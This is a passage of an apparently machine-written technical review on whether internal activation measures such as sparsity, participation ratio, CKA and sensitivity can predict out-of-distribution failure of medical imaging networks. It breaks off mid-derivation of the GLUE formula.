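# Internal activation measures as predictors of out-of-distribution failure in neural networks

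## What the measures are meant to predict

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a chest radiograph, into an output, such as a probability of pneumonia, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units. A unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, which is called the unit's activation for that input. In image networks, the units form groups called filters, each of which responds to one visual pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a set of example images.

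An activation measure is any number computed from a network's internal activations, such as their mean, their spread or the share of units that stay at zero. Researchers study these measures because networks that do well on data like their training data can fail on data from elsewhere, often with nothing unusual in the output. They apply the measures mainly to medical imaging, because scanners and patients differ between hospitals and an unnoticed error can harm a patient. Doctors who use a network for diagnosis normally read only its output, which is one or two numbers for a yes-or-no diagnosis. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 activations in its last layer before the output and millions more in earlier layers.

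### Four ways in which new data can differ

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a source that differs in appearance, population or classes. Usage varies in borderline cases, such as data from a new scanner. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, classifies these as "covariate-shifted in-distribution" data because the possible diagnoses stay the same. In the wider usage, such data count as OOD because a new scanner alone can make a network fail.

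*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) defines these differences precisely. Let $Z$ be the patient's true anatomy and $X$ the image, which is an imperfect measurement of $Z$. In an acquisition shift, a different scanner, resolution or protocol changes $P(X \mid Z)$, so the same anatomy produces a different image. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024), Guo, Lu and colleagues trained networks on scans from one manufacturer or group of manufacturers and tested them on scans from another, ten times for each set-up. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case receives a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on Siemens scans to find tumours in prostate MRI scored 0.791 on Siemens scans but 0.505 on the others. When the network was trained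 on the other scans and tested on Siemens scans, the loss was only 0.035. CT networks lost 0.02 on average, which Guo and colleagues attribute to CT scanners being more standardised.

A second kind of change is in the patients. Sites may differ in the frequency of the disease, $P(Y)$, and in the anatomy of the population, $P(Z)$, through age, sex or ancestry. Both differed in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*. At Duke University, where the model originated, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's. A difference in prevalence changes how often a positive reading is correct, even when every type of mass looks the same everywhere. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of malignant masses (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of benign ones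 (its specificity). Its positive readings would be correct 79% of the time with Duke's mix of cases and 62% of the time with Emory's.

Image quality can also be poor. Gutbrod and colleagues use video of gallbladder operations in which smoke from burnt tissue hides the instruments that the network should identify. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports that poor image quality lowered performance considerably in simulations, and that hospitals may not routinely assess quality once a system is in use.

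The last kind is a class absent from the training data. One of the OpenMIBOOD networks separates healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease. Given a scan with a stroke lesion or a large tumour, it can output only "healthy" or "Alzheimer's", and neither label describes what is wrong with the patient.

### How far performance falls between hospitals

The direct way to find out whether a model works at a new hospital is to test it on labelled data from a site that supplied no training data, which is called external validation. Only a minority of medical AI systems undergo it, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, which also cites a systematic review in which performance fell by more than 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, in almost a quarter of externally validated deep learning studies. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence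 in radiology* reviews six studies, and external results were worse in all of them. The performance of one prostate MRI classifier fell only from 0.95 to 0.91, while the specificity of another system fell from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives the most complete results for one type of image, the chest X-ray. Rafferty and Rajan used four large public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. They kept only X-rays taken in one standard frontal view, mapped the labels onto six shared categories and trained seven network architectures on each collection. They then tested each of the 28 models on held-out X-rays from its own collection and from the other three.

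On data from the same source as their training data, the models' average AUROC over the six categories ranged from 0.742 to 0.944. Of the 84 results on external data, 81 were lower than the same model's result on its own source, and many were close to chance. The largest drop was from 0.941 to 0.480, for a network trained on PadChest and tested on MIMIC-CXR. Fixed decision thresholds made performance worse. Rafferty and Rajan set each threshold on data from the training source and left it unchanged, as a hospital usually would. A ResNet-50 trained on ChestX-ray14 then had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR, so it flagged nearly every film for every finding.

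Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the loss depended more on the pair of collections than on the architecture. For example, all seven architectures trained on PadChest scored between 0.806 and 0.830 on ChestX-ray14 and between 0.533 and 0.646 on CheXpert. Other pairs fit the conclusion less well. ResNet101 and ResNeXt101, both trained on MIMIC-CXR, scored 0.872 and 0.875 on that collection but 0.860 and 0.485 on PadChest. Part of that 0.375 gap on PadChest may be noise, since the collection had only 48 films with a collapsed lung, of which perhaps five fell into the test portion. But one category out of six can move the average by at most 0.17. Rafferty and Rajan trained each model from only one random seed, so the study cannot show whether the architecture or luck in training made the difference. Some of the loss may also come from labels that mean slightly different things, rather than from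 the images, because software extracted most of the labels from written reports by methods that differed between collections.

Differences between models stand out more in *U-Bench* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which compares 100 published variants of the U-Net. The U-Net has been the dominant design for a decade in segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or lesion in an image. Tang, Dong and colleagues trained the variants on 20 datasets and tested them on those datasets and on eight others that shared the type of image and the task but came from different sources. They scored each model by the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap, divided by the total area the two cover together.

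On in-domain data, over 80% of the variants brought no statistically significant improvement on the original U-Net. On the unseen datasets, in three quarters of the image types, more than half of the variants that beat the U-Net did so significantly. The original U-Net ranked 25th on in-domain data and 72nd on unseen data, and only five of the ten best in-domain variants were also among the ten best on unseen data. In-domain results therefore only partly predict how models rank on unseen data. Of the 100 papers behind the variants, 84% included no test on unseen data.

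The two studies are compatible because the pair of sites can set the general level of performance while models that look equal at the original site still perform differently at the new one. A hospital therefore has reason to ask both how much performance it should expect to lose and which model would lose least.

### Three prediction tasks

Choosing between models is the task with the least to go on. The developer has several trained networks and labelled ID data, and nothing at all from the site where the chosen network will work. An activation measure assigns each network a number, and the numbers put the networks in order. To score the measure, researchers obtain labelled OOD data afterwards, rank the networks by their actual performance and compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ networks without ties it is

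$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give -1 and unrelated ones come out near 0. Tang and colleagues used this score for a program that recommends segmentation networks from properties of a dataset, such as how sharp the outlines are. On two datasets kept out of its training, its ranking by accuracy correlated at 0.36 with the true one, a weak agreement.

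Estimating a performance drop involves one network and a particular hospital, which can supply images, often thousands, but no diagnoses to check the network against. The measure compares the network's activations on these unlabelled images with its activations on ID data. Its value should grow with the drop, which is ID performance minus performance at the new site. Researchers evaluate the measure by its correlation with the drop over many sites or datasets, since a correlation computed from only a few is unreliable. A high correlation means that the measure ranks sites correctly by the size of their drop. To tell whether a given value means a drop of 0.02 or 0.2, researchers must first fit a conversion on sites where the drop is known.

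The answer also depends on which performance metric the measure is meant to predict. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 study, took a pneumonia classifier trained on children's radiographs from Guangzhou and tested it on data from Qatar and Bangladesh. Its AUROC on the new data was still 0.949, but its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% because 41% of the normal radiographs were on the wrong side of the classification threshold. A hospital relying on a measure that correctly predicted little loss of AUROC would not have expected this drop in accuracy.

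The third task is flagging single scans. After the network diagnoses a new scan, a score computed from the network's activations, usually by comparing them with stored ID activations, should show whether a doctor needs to look again. AUROC is used here too, but for the warning score instead of the diagnosis. Its meaning depends on which scans count as positives. OOD detection counts scans from outside the training distribution, while failure detection counts scans the network gets wrong, whatever their source.

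Detecting OOD inputs can be very different from predicting failures. Rafferty and Rajan trained a classifier to identify which collection a radiograph came from, and it was almost always right, so the source of a film is easy to detect. But a detector that gave every film from a new hospital the same high warning score, and every familiar film a low one, would be perfect at OOD detection and still have an AUROC of 0.5 for failures within that hospital. It would send the correctly read films back to the doctor along with the misread ones. It would also miss every error on familiar films.

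### Why confidence scores may not suffice

Most classifiers already come with a warning score. Their last step, called softmax, converts a raw score $z_k$ for each class into a probability,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and users commonly read the largest $p_k$ as the network's confidence. Softmax discards information, however. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88, and so do 12 and 10, because only the difference counts. In a two-class ResNet-50 that difference is a single weighted sum of the 2,048 activations in the last layer. The activations can move in any of the 2,047 remaining directions and leave the confidence exactly where it was.

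Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) show in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that this loss matters in practice. They compared batches of unlabelled images with reference images, using either the distribution of a network's output probabilities or activations from the last layer of an image encoder. The output test was better at detecting changes in disease frequency. With 250 examinations per batch, it detected changes of mammography scanner in 25% of cases, while the activation tests detected them in at least 80%, unless the encoder had random weights. An earlier benchmark on retinal images, which they cite, found a similar activation-based test less accurate than the output test, so the advantage of activations depends on the setting and the encoder.

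A measure that detects images from a new scanner does not necessarily detect errors. If activations shift in a direction that leaves the output unchanged, a correct diagnosis stays correct. Such a shift can predict failure only indirectly, when the network's learned rule also works less well on the images that cause it. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the central one for activation measures.

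Confidence has a poor record of detecting errors. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine widely used confidence scores on six medical datasets without any shift and judged failure detection "far from being solved". Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, also tested shifted data. They call an error with high confidence a silent failure. They removed the least confident cases step by step and averaged the error rate among the remaining cases over all the steps. With plain softmax confidence, this average was 15.3% on chest radiographs from the training sources and 23.1% on those from a new source. On skin lesions it was about 0.5% without a shift and 0.8% at new clinics, but confidence was nearly useless when the test lesions belonged to subtypes absent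 from training, where the average was 49.3%.

None of the more elaborate scores in that comparison was reliable either, and most did no better overall than plain softmax confidence, which needs no extra computation. An activation measure has to improve on that baseline to be worth using. The best overall performer averaged the softmax output over repeated runs with randomly disabled units, but it only reduced errors from 23.1% to 22.1% on radiographs from a new source.

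## Recording activations and reducing them to numbers

An activation measure can improve on softmax confidence only if the recording keeps information that the output discards. Researchers run a fixed set of images through the trained network and store the activations from one or more chosen layers. They then average each filter's activations over all positions in the image, which leaves one number per filter and image. For $M$ images and $N$ filters, this gives an $M \times N$ table whose entry $z_{ij}$ is the average activation of filter $j$ on image $i$. Finally, they reduce the table to one or a few numbers.

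### Choosing the layers

Researchers usually record activations from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, do so because the network's decision is a weighted sum of these activations. This layer is also small. For a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, the first layer of ResNet-50 has 802,816 activations, almost 400 times as many as the penultimate layer. But training fits the late layers most closely to the training task, so they may have lost information that would matter outside it.

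Early layers respond to edges, textures and brightness, which a new scanner changes directly. In *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones*, Shirokikh, Zakazov and colleagues (2020) trained networks to outline the brain in MRI scans from six sources. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between predicted and true outlines fell from 0.85–0.89 to as low as 0.09 on scans from a new source. They then retrained parts of the network on labelled scans from that source. Retraining the first layers worked significantly better than retraining the last ones in almost every set-up, and better than retraining the whole network when labelled scans were scarce. The likely reason, according to *Anatomy of Domain Shift Impact on U-Net Layers in MRI Segmentation* (2021), is that scans from different sources differ mostly in intensity, while the anatomy looks similar.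 These results indirectly support recording early layers when the concern is a change in how images are acquired, but the best layers to retrain may not be the best for predicting errors.

In a U-Net, there is also a choice between recording the encoder and the decoder. The encoder reduces the image to coarser and coarser maps, and the decoder expands them into a full-size outline. Skip connections copy each encoder map to the decoder layer of the same resolution. The coarsest maps, in the middle, summarise the whole image in few numbers, but a change in the image can bypass them and reach the outline through the skip connections. The last decoder maps reflect everything that determines the outline, but they are large, and averaging them over positions removes the location of the organ, which the network is meant to find. *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation*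 (2024) describes the published results on which layers are most sensitive to a shift as contradictory, so it is safer to record both halves.

Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, so they have no filter maps to average. The tokens pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention module exchanges information between tokens, then a feedforward network expands each token to four times its length, applies an activation function and compresses it back. Researchers often record only the class token, an extra token that collects information from all the patches.

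### Which parts of a vision transformer keep useful information

In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) compared eight recording points in every block of a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, trained on the photograph collection ImageNet-21k. They recorded the class token at each point for 11 datasets that included flowers, pets, sketches, clip art and small photographs with added noise or blur. At each point they trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the frozen network's activations as input. High probe accuracy means the activations still contain the information needed to tell the classes apart.

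Odonnat and colleagues found that probes on intermediate layers did better than probes on the last layers for the datasets they consider furthest from the training data. When they fine-tuned the whole network on the dataset first, probes on the last layers did best. They conclude that the shift makes probes on late layers do worse. But they did not measure the shift directly. They ranked the datasets by the fine-tuned network's accuracy, so a dataset that is hard for any network, such as one with heavy noise, counts as a large shift.

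The recording point within a block mattered too. Activations taken just after the feedforward network's activation function gave the best probe on seven datasets, all of corrupted or drawn images. These probes were 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points more accurate than probes on the block's output, the usual recording point. On ordinary small photographs, flowers and pets, the same activations gave the worst probe, 5.0 to 6.8 points below the block's output. On the other eight datasets, the compressed tokens at the end of the feedforward network gave the worst probe. Odonnat and colleagues recommend using the normalised tokens that enter the feedforward network when the size of the shift is unknown, because probes on these tokens were never more than 0.4 points worse than probes on the block's output.

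The comparison uses the best layer for each dataset, which a hospital without labels could not identify. The probes also learned from labelled examples of the new data. They show that a layer retains useful information, but the network's own output, fixed during earlier training, may not use it. The study covers one network and no medical images.

### Choosing the images and averaging over positions

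Models being compared must receive the same images, prepared in the same way. Researchers turn off dropout and random cropping or flipping, since these would change the activations from run to run. They usually prefer ID images that the network did not train on, because its responses to memorised images may be unusually uniform.

The mix of patients also affects activation measures. If a filter responds to malignant masses, its average activation will be higher at a hospital where more patients have cancer, even if the masses look no different there. When diagnoses are available, researchers can avoid this by computing a measure within each class and averaging over the classes. Without diagnoses from a new hospital, they may mistake a difference in prevalence for a difference in image appearance.

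Averaging over positions saves storage but loses detail. In a 7 by 7 map, a filter with an activation of 4.9 at one position and zero elsewhere has the same average, 0.1, as a filter with an activation of 0.1 everywhere. The first pattern could come from a small lesion and the second from a slight haze over the whole image. Recording the maximum as well as the average would distinguish them.

### Describing single units

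The simplest measures describe how one unit's activation is distributed over the images. For unit $j$, the mean and variance are

$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(z_{ij}-\mu_j)^2,$$

and the skewness and kurtosis are

$$\text{skew}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{z_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurt}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{z_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^4.$$

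A change in a unit's mean activation between two sets of images indicates that the pattern it detects has become more or less common or looks different. A unit with a variance near zero does not help to tell images apart. Skewness measures asymmetry, and kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values. For a bell-shaped distribution, skewness is 0 and kurtosis is 3. A unit with an activation of 0 on nine images out of ten and 1 on the tenth has a skewness of 2.7 and a kurtosis of 8.1. A network with many such units could be relying on narrow cues, such as a text marker in the corner of a radiograph, which may be missing at another hospital. But a unit that detects a rare disease has the same profile, so high skewness and kurtosis alone are not evidence of fragility.

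Sparsity is the share of activations that are zero, or within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$S = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(|z_{ij}|\le\varepsilon\right).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Having few units respond to each image could help or hurt robustness, because a disturbance in one pattern affects few others, but the network also has fewer alternative cues to use. Published values need checking, because Chou and colleagues describe higher values as meaning more silent units, but their formula counts the activations that are not zero. Averaging over positions also changes the result, since a filter's average is zero only if the filter is silent everywhere in the image.

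### Describing how units vary together

Two units may respond to almost the same images, in which case the second adds little information. The covariance of units $j$ and $k$ is

$$\Sigma_{jk} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(z_{ij}-\mu_j)(z_{ik}-\mu_k).$$

Chou and colleagues average the absolute value of this number over all pairs of different units. A network with a low average should be more robust, because a network with several independent cues can lose one and still use the others. They cite an experiment in which training networks to have more varied and less correlated activations improved OOD performance on images and video.

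The covariances of all pairs form a matrix $\Sigma$, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ give the variance of the activations along perpendicular directions. The participation ratio counts the directions over which the activations are effectively spread:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give $6^2/(16+1+1) = 36/18 = 2$. The count is below 3 because one of the three directions has most of the variance. Eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 2 have the same total and give $36/12 = 3$.

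Effective rank is an alternative count, based on entropy. It turns the eigenvalues into shares of the total variance, $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j \lambda_j$, and takes

$$ER = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 have shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which give an effective rank of about 2.4. Eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 2 give an effective rank of 3. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out that effective rank is never lower than the participation ratio, and that the two are equal when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

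Published effective ranks are not always comparable, because the definition varies. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) uses two versions. One takes shares of the variances, as above, and the other, RankMe, takes shares of the singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the variances. In the example, the square roots are 2, 1 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 2.8 instead of 2.4. RankMe also skips the centring step, so the average activation counts as a separate direction.

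High and low dimensionality are both plausibly linked to robustness. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses RankMe to compare networks for microscope images of tissue at different magnifications, and treats a high value as a sign of richer information. Low dimensionality within a class makes the classes easier to separate, and Chou and colleagues cite work that links it to higher accuracy on ID data. But they hypothesise that too much compression makes a network overspecialised, so that it keeps only the few features that sufficed for the training classes. They also define an effective dimension and a utility score that give more weight to the images that matter most for separating classes.

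Dimensionality describes the shape of a cloud of activations and ignores its size. Eigenvalues of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.002 still give a participation ratio of 3. A measure of within-class collapse, NC1, takes the size into account. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of activations around their own class means, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and $C$ the number of classes. Then

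$$NC1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is a pseudo-inverse, which replaces ordinary division for matrices that have no inverse. Suppose a single unit has class means of -1 and 1 and a variance of 0.1 within each class. The variance between classes is 1, so NC1 is $0.1/2 = 0.05$. A low value means that the network treats all images in a class almost alike. That makes for clear decisions on familiar images, but the differences it has removed may be the ones needed to recognise an unfamiliar case.

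### Comparing layers and networks with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two layers find the same images similar. The layers may belong to one network or to two, and may have different numbers of units. Let $X$ and $Y$ be their activation tables for the same $M$ images, with each unit's mean subtracted. The matrix $K = XX^\top$ contains a similarity score for every pair of images in the first layer, and $L = YY^\top$ contains the scores for the second. Linear CKA is

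$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KK)\,\text{tr}(LL)}}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations by scoring how similar each pair of images is within each set, then comparing the scores. It is 1 if the two sets of scores are proportional and 0 if the two sets of activations are uncorrelated. A researcher can apply it to one layer's activations on clean images and on distorted copies, where a high value suggests that the distortion left the relations between images intact. CKA requires each image in one set to have a counterpart in the other, so it cannot directly compare images of different patients from two hospitals. Representation shift, which measures the distance between distributions of activations, does not need matched images.

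CKA can be high for layers that have nothing in common. Each image's similarity with itself is always positive, and these diagonal entries of $K$ and $L$ dominate when there are few images and many units. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random tables. If both have $N$ units, it simplifies to

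$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{N}{N+M+1}.$$

Standard centered kernel alignment (CKA) would give two unrelated layers of 2,048 units a similarity score of 0.95 on 100 images and 0.17 on 10,000. A debiased version removes the influence of the diagonal of the similarity matrices, where each image is compared with itself, and stays near zero for unrelated layers. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding random noise to activations raised standard CKA but not the debiased version. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the debiased version can give values that are too low when researchers record only a sample of the units, though in an artificial network they can record all of them.

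In *HyperSpace*, Joutard, Pietsch and Prevost (2024) used CKA to measure how similar the layers of U-Nets are. They trained a hypernetwork, which generates another network's weights, to produce a U-Net suited to any image resolution. They computed CKA between all pairs of layers, using 437 brain tumour scans at resolutions from 0.94 to 2 millimetres. The similarities between layers within a U-Net changed little with resolution, though layers joined by a skip connection were slightly more alike in U-Nets for coarser images. When they compared the U-Net for 1 millimetre scans with others from the same hypernetwork, the central layers differed most. U-Nets from hypernetworks with different random seeds had similar early layers, but their coarse central layers no longer matched one to one.

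The central layers of two separately trained U-Nets may therefore compute different things, and a difference in an activation measure there need not reflect a difference in robustness. Part of the contrast between early and central layers could come from the bias in CKA. Joutard and colleagues used crops of 32 by 32 by 32 positions, so each filter has 32,768 activations at full resolution but only 64 after the resolution is halved three times. Without debiasing, CKA would be most inflated in the early layers, where they found the most similarity.

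### Measuring sensitivity to a change in the image

Sensitivity is the change in activation per unit change in the input. For an image $x$ and a distorted copy $h(x)$, it is

$$D = \frac{\lVert z(x)-z(h(x))\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the overall size of a difference. This measure has the most direct link to robustness, since an activation that does not change cannot cause a later layer to make an error. It requires a matching pair of images, however, so researchers normally simulate the distortion, and the result may not carry over to a real change of scanner.

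Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured sensitivity throughout a ResNet-18 trained on photographs. They classed an activation as robust if its sensitivity was below a threshold. The share of robust activations fell from early to late layers under noise, fog and 13 other distortions. This trend is hard to interpret if deeper layers have larger activations. Dividing by the number of activations in a layer, a common normalisation, would not correct for this difference in size.

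In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether robust filters matter for the output. They ranked the filters in the first stage by sensitivity, kept the less sensitive half and set the rest to zero. They then trained a new linear output layer on clean images, measured how much accuracy fell on distorted ones, and repeated the test with the more sensitive half. Accuracy fell less with the less sensitive filters for all 15 distortions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the network and observed the effect. But a filter that hardly responds to anything also has low sensitivity, and a network with lower accuracy on clean images has less accuracy to lose.

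Yang and colleagues also built a training method that selects robust filters and adds altered copies of them. The method raised accuracy on distorted photographs from 32.9% to 34.8% when applied after the first stage, but lowered it to 30.6% when applied after the last stage. These results, like the MRI results of Shirokikh and colleagues, suggest that early layers are the best place to correct a change in image appearance.

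### Why raw magnitudes cannot be compared between models

Many image networks use the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a unit with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and activation $a = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$, which passes $va$ to a unit in the next layer through an outgoing weight $v$. Multiply $w$ and $b$ by 10 and divide every outgoing weight by 10. Because ReLU only removes negative numbers, the new activation is

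$$\text{ReLU}(10\,w\cdot x + 10\,b) = 10\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b) = 10a,$$

and the next unit receives $(v/10)(10a) = va$, exactly as before. Every prediction is the same for every possible image, so the two networks are equally robust. Yet the unit's mean activation is ten times larger. The same change is possible for every unit in a layer, and its effect depends on the measure.

| Measure | All units in the layer multiplied by 10 | One unit multiplied by 10 |
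|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 times larger | 10 times larger for that unit |
| Variance | 100 times larger | 100 times larger for that unit |
| Skewness and kurtosis | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Sparsity, counting exact zeros | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Covariance between different units | 100 times larger | 10 times larger for pairs with that unit |
| Participation ratio and effective rank | Unchanged | Can change |
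| NC1 | Unchanged | Can change |
| CKA with another layer | Unchanged | Can change |
| Sensitivity | 10 times larger | 10 times larger for that unit |

The effect on dimensionality can be large. Three uncorrelated units, each with a variance of 2, have a participation ratio of 3. If one unit's activation becomes ten times larger, its variance rises to 200 and the ratio drops to 1.04. Someone who took low dimensionality as a warning would reject the rescaled network, even though it makes exactly the same predictions as the original.

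Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, because most training methods penalise large weights and so favour a balance between incoming and outgoing ones. But the strength of the penalty affects the scale of the activations, and Chou and colleagues varied it, among other settings, between their models. Batch normalisation standardises each filter during training, but the problem remains because it then multiplies the result by a learned factor, which can be 10 times larger instead. Vision transformers often use activation functions for which the ReLU argument does not hold exactly, but their normalisation layers have similar learned factors.

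Dividing all activations in a layer by their average size corrects for a common scale but not for differences between units. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation corrects for both and turns the covariances into correlations, so the participation ratio and effective rank no longer depend on scale. However, a unit with tiny, irrelevant variations then counts as much as one that strongly affects the diagnosis, and a unit that never varies has to be left out. Multiplying each activation by the size of the unit's outgoing weights instead also cancels the factor of 10, and the result still reflects the unit's influence on the next layer.

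The standard deviations should come from one set of ID images and stay fixed. If a researcher standardised the activations from each hospital separately, every unit would have the same variance at both hospitals, and part of the shift the measure is meant to detect would disappear. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) explains that some rank measures count the directions whose size exceeds a fixed number, while others count those whose size exceeds a fraction of the largest. With a fixed number, multiplying all the activations by the same constant can change the count.

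Raw magnitudes can still be compared across images within a single model, because the weights are the same for every image. Yang and colleagues, for example, use the size of the first layer's output to decide whether an image is distorted.

### How many images the measures need

A sample of $M$ images can show variation in at most $M-1$ directions, so a small sample makes activations look lower-dimensional than they are. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio. When researchers record all the units, it reduces to

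$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}.$$

If the true dimensionality is 50, the rule gives about 25 for 50 images, 45 for 500 and 49.5 for 5,000. This is a serious problem in medicine, where some diagnoses are rare. A disease with 50 scans could appear to have about half the dimensionality of healthy tissue with 5,000 scans, even if the true value for both is 50.

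The usual formula is biased because it multiplies an image's activations by themselves. Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over combinations of different images. They tested the correction on the language model Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences per language and 4,096 activations per sentence. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected values were much too low but still rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right pattern. Equal sample sizes may therefore be enough to rank layers or models, but absolute values need the correction.

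Effective rank is also biased when the sample is small. *RankMe* (2022) reports that 10,000 images were enough to reach over 95% of the final value for outputs with 2,048 dimensions. Few medical datasets have that many images for each class. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) divides the logarithm of the effective rank by the logarithm of its maximum, which is the smaller of the number of images and the number of units. This makes layers of different widths easier to compare but does not correct the bias from a small sample. Given enough images, an effective rank of 50 becomes 0.85 for a layer of 100 units and 0.51 for one of 2,048.

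Noise has the opposite effect, because it adds variance in every direction. If it adds 1 to the eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio rises from 2 to about 2.5. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of language models, found that the variance that causes this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so the models it compared needed very different corrections. The study removes the noise by splitting the data into two halves and keeping only the variation they share. In medical imaging, repeat scans of the same patients could replace the two halves, since the anatomy stays the same while the noise changes.

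## Choosing between trained models from in-distribution activations

A developer who trains a network with several settings often ends up with candidates that do about equally well on in-distribution (ID) test data. ID accuracy then gives little reason to prefer one, even if the candidates would perform very differently on other data. Chou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested whether ID activations can separate such candidates. They modeled their approach on medicine, where doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body processes it. An activation measure could likewise predict failure without explaining it.

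### Class manifolds and the critical number of neurons

An image's activations in the penultimate layer define a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The images of one class form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues fill in the space between these points and call the resulting solid shape the class manifold. A linear output layer can tell two classes apart without error if a flat surface fits between their manifolds.

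The critical number of neurons (units), $N_{\text{crit}}$, measures how easily two manifolds can be separated. It is the smallest number of dimensions a random subspace can have such that, in at least half of all random projections, a flat surface still fits between the projected manifolds. A low $N_{\text{crit}}$ means that the classes are far apart or compact, since a few random combinations of units are enough to distinguish them.

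Chou and colleagues use a theory called GLUE, short for Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency, which breaks this number down into three properties of the manifolds:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}.$$

$P$ is the number of manifolds. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ counts the directions in which images of one class differ from each other. The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the size of these differences relative to the class centre. The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses a class without making it easier to separate from the others. Classes are easier to separate when the dimension and radius are small and the utility is large.

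The effective dimension gives borderline images more weight than typical ones, whereas the participation ratio treats all images of a class alike. GLUE draws many random directions and, for each one, finds the points in the manifolds that capture as much of that direction as possible. These anchor points tend to lie where the manifolds are hardest to separate.

The formula is true by construction. GLUE computes three averages over the random directions. Let $A$ be the average squared length of the part of a random direction that the anchor points capture, and $B$ the same quantity for the anchor points' deviations from their class centres. $C$ is a version of $B$ that shrinks when the deviations are small compared with the centres. The definitions are $N_{\text{crit}}=A$, $D_{\text{eff}}=B/P$, $1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}=B/C$ and $\Psi_{\text{eff}}=C/A$. Substituting them into the right-hand side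 gives

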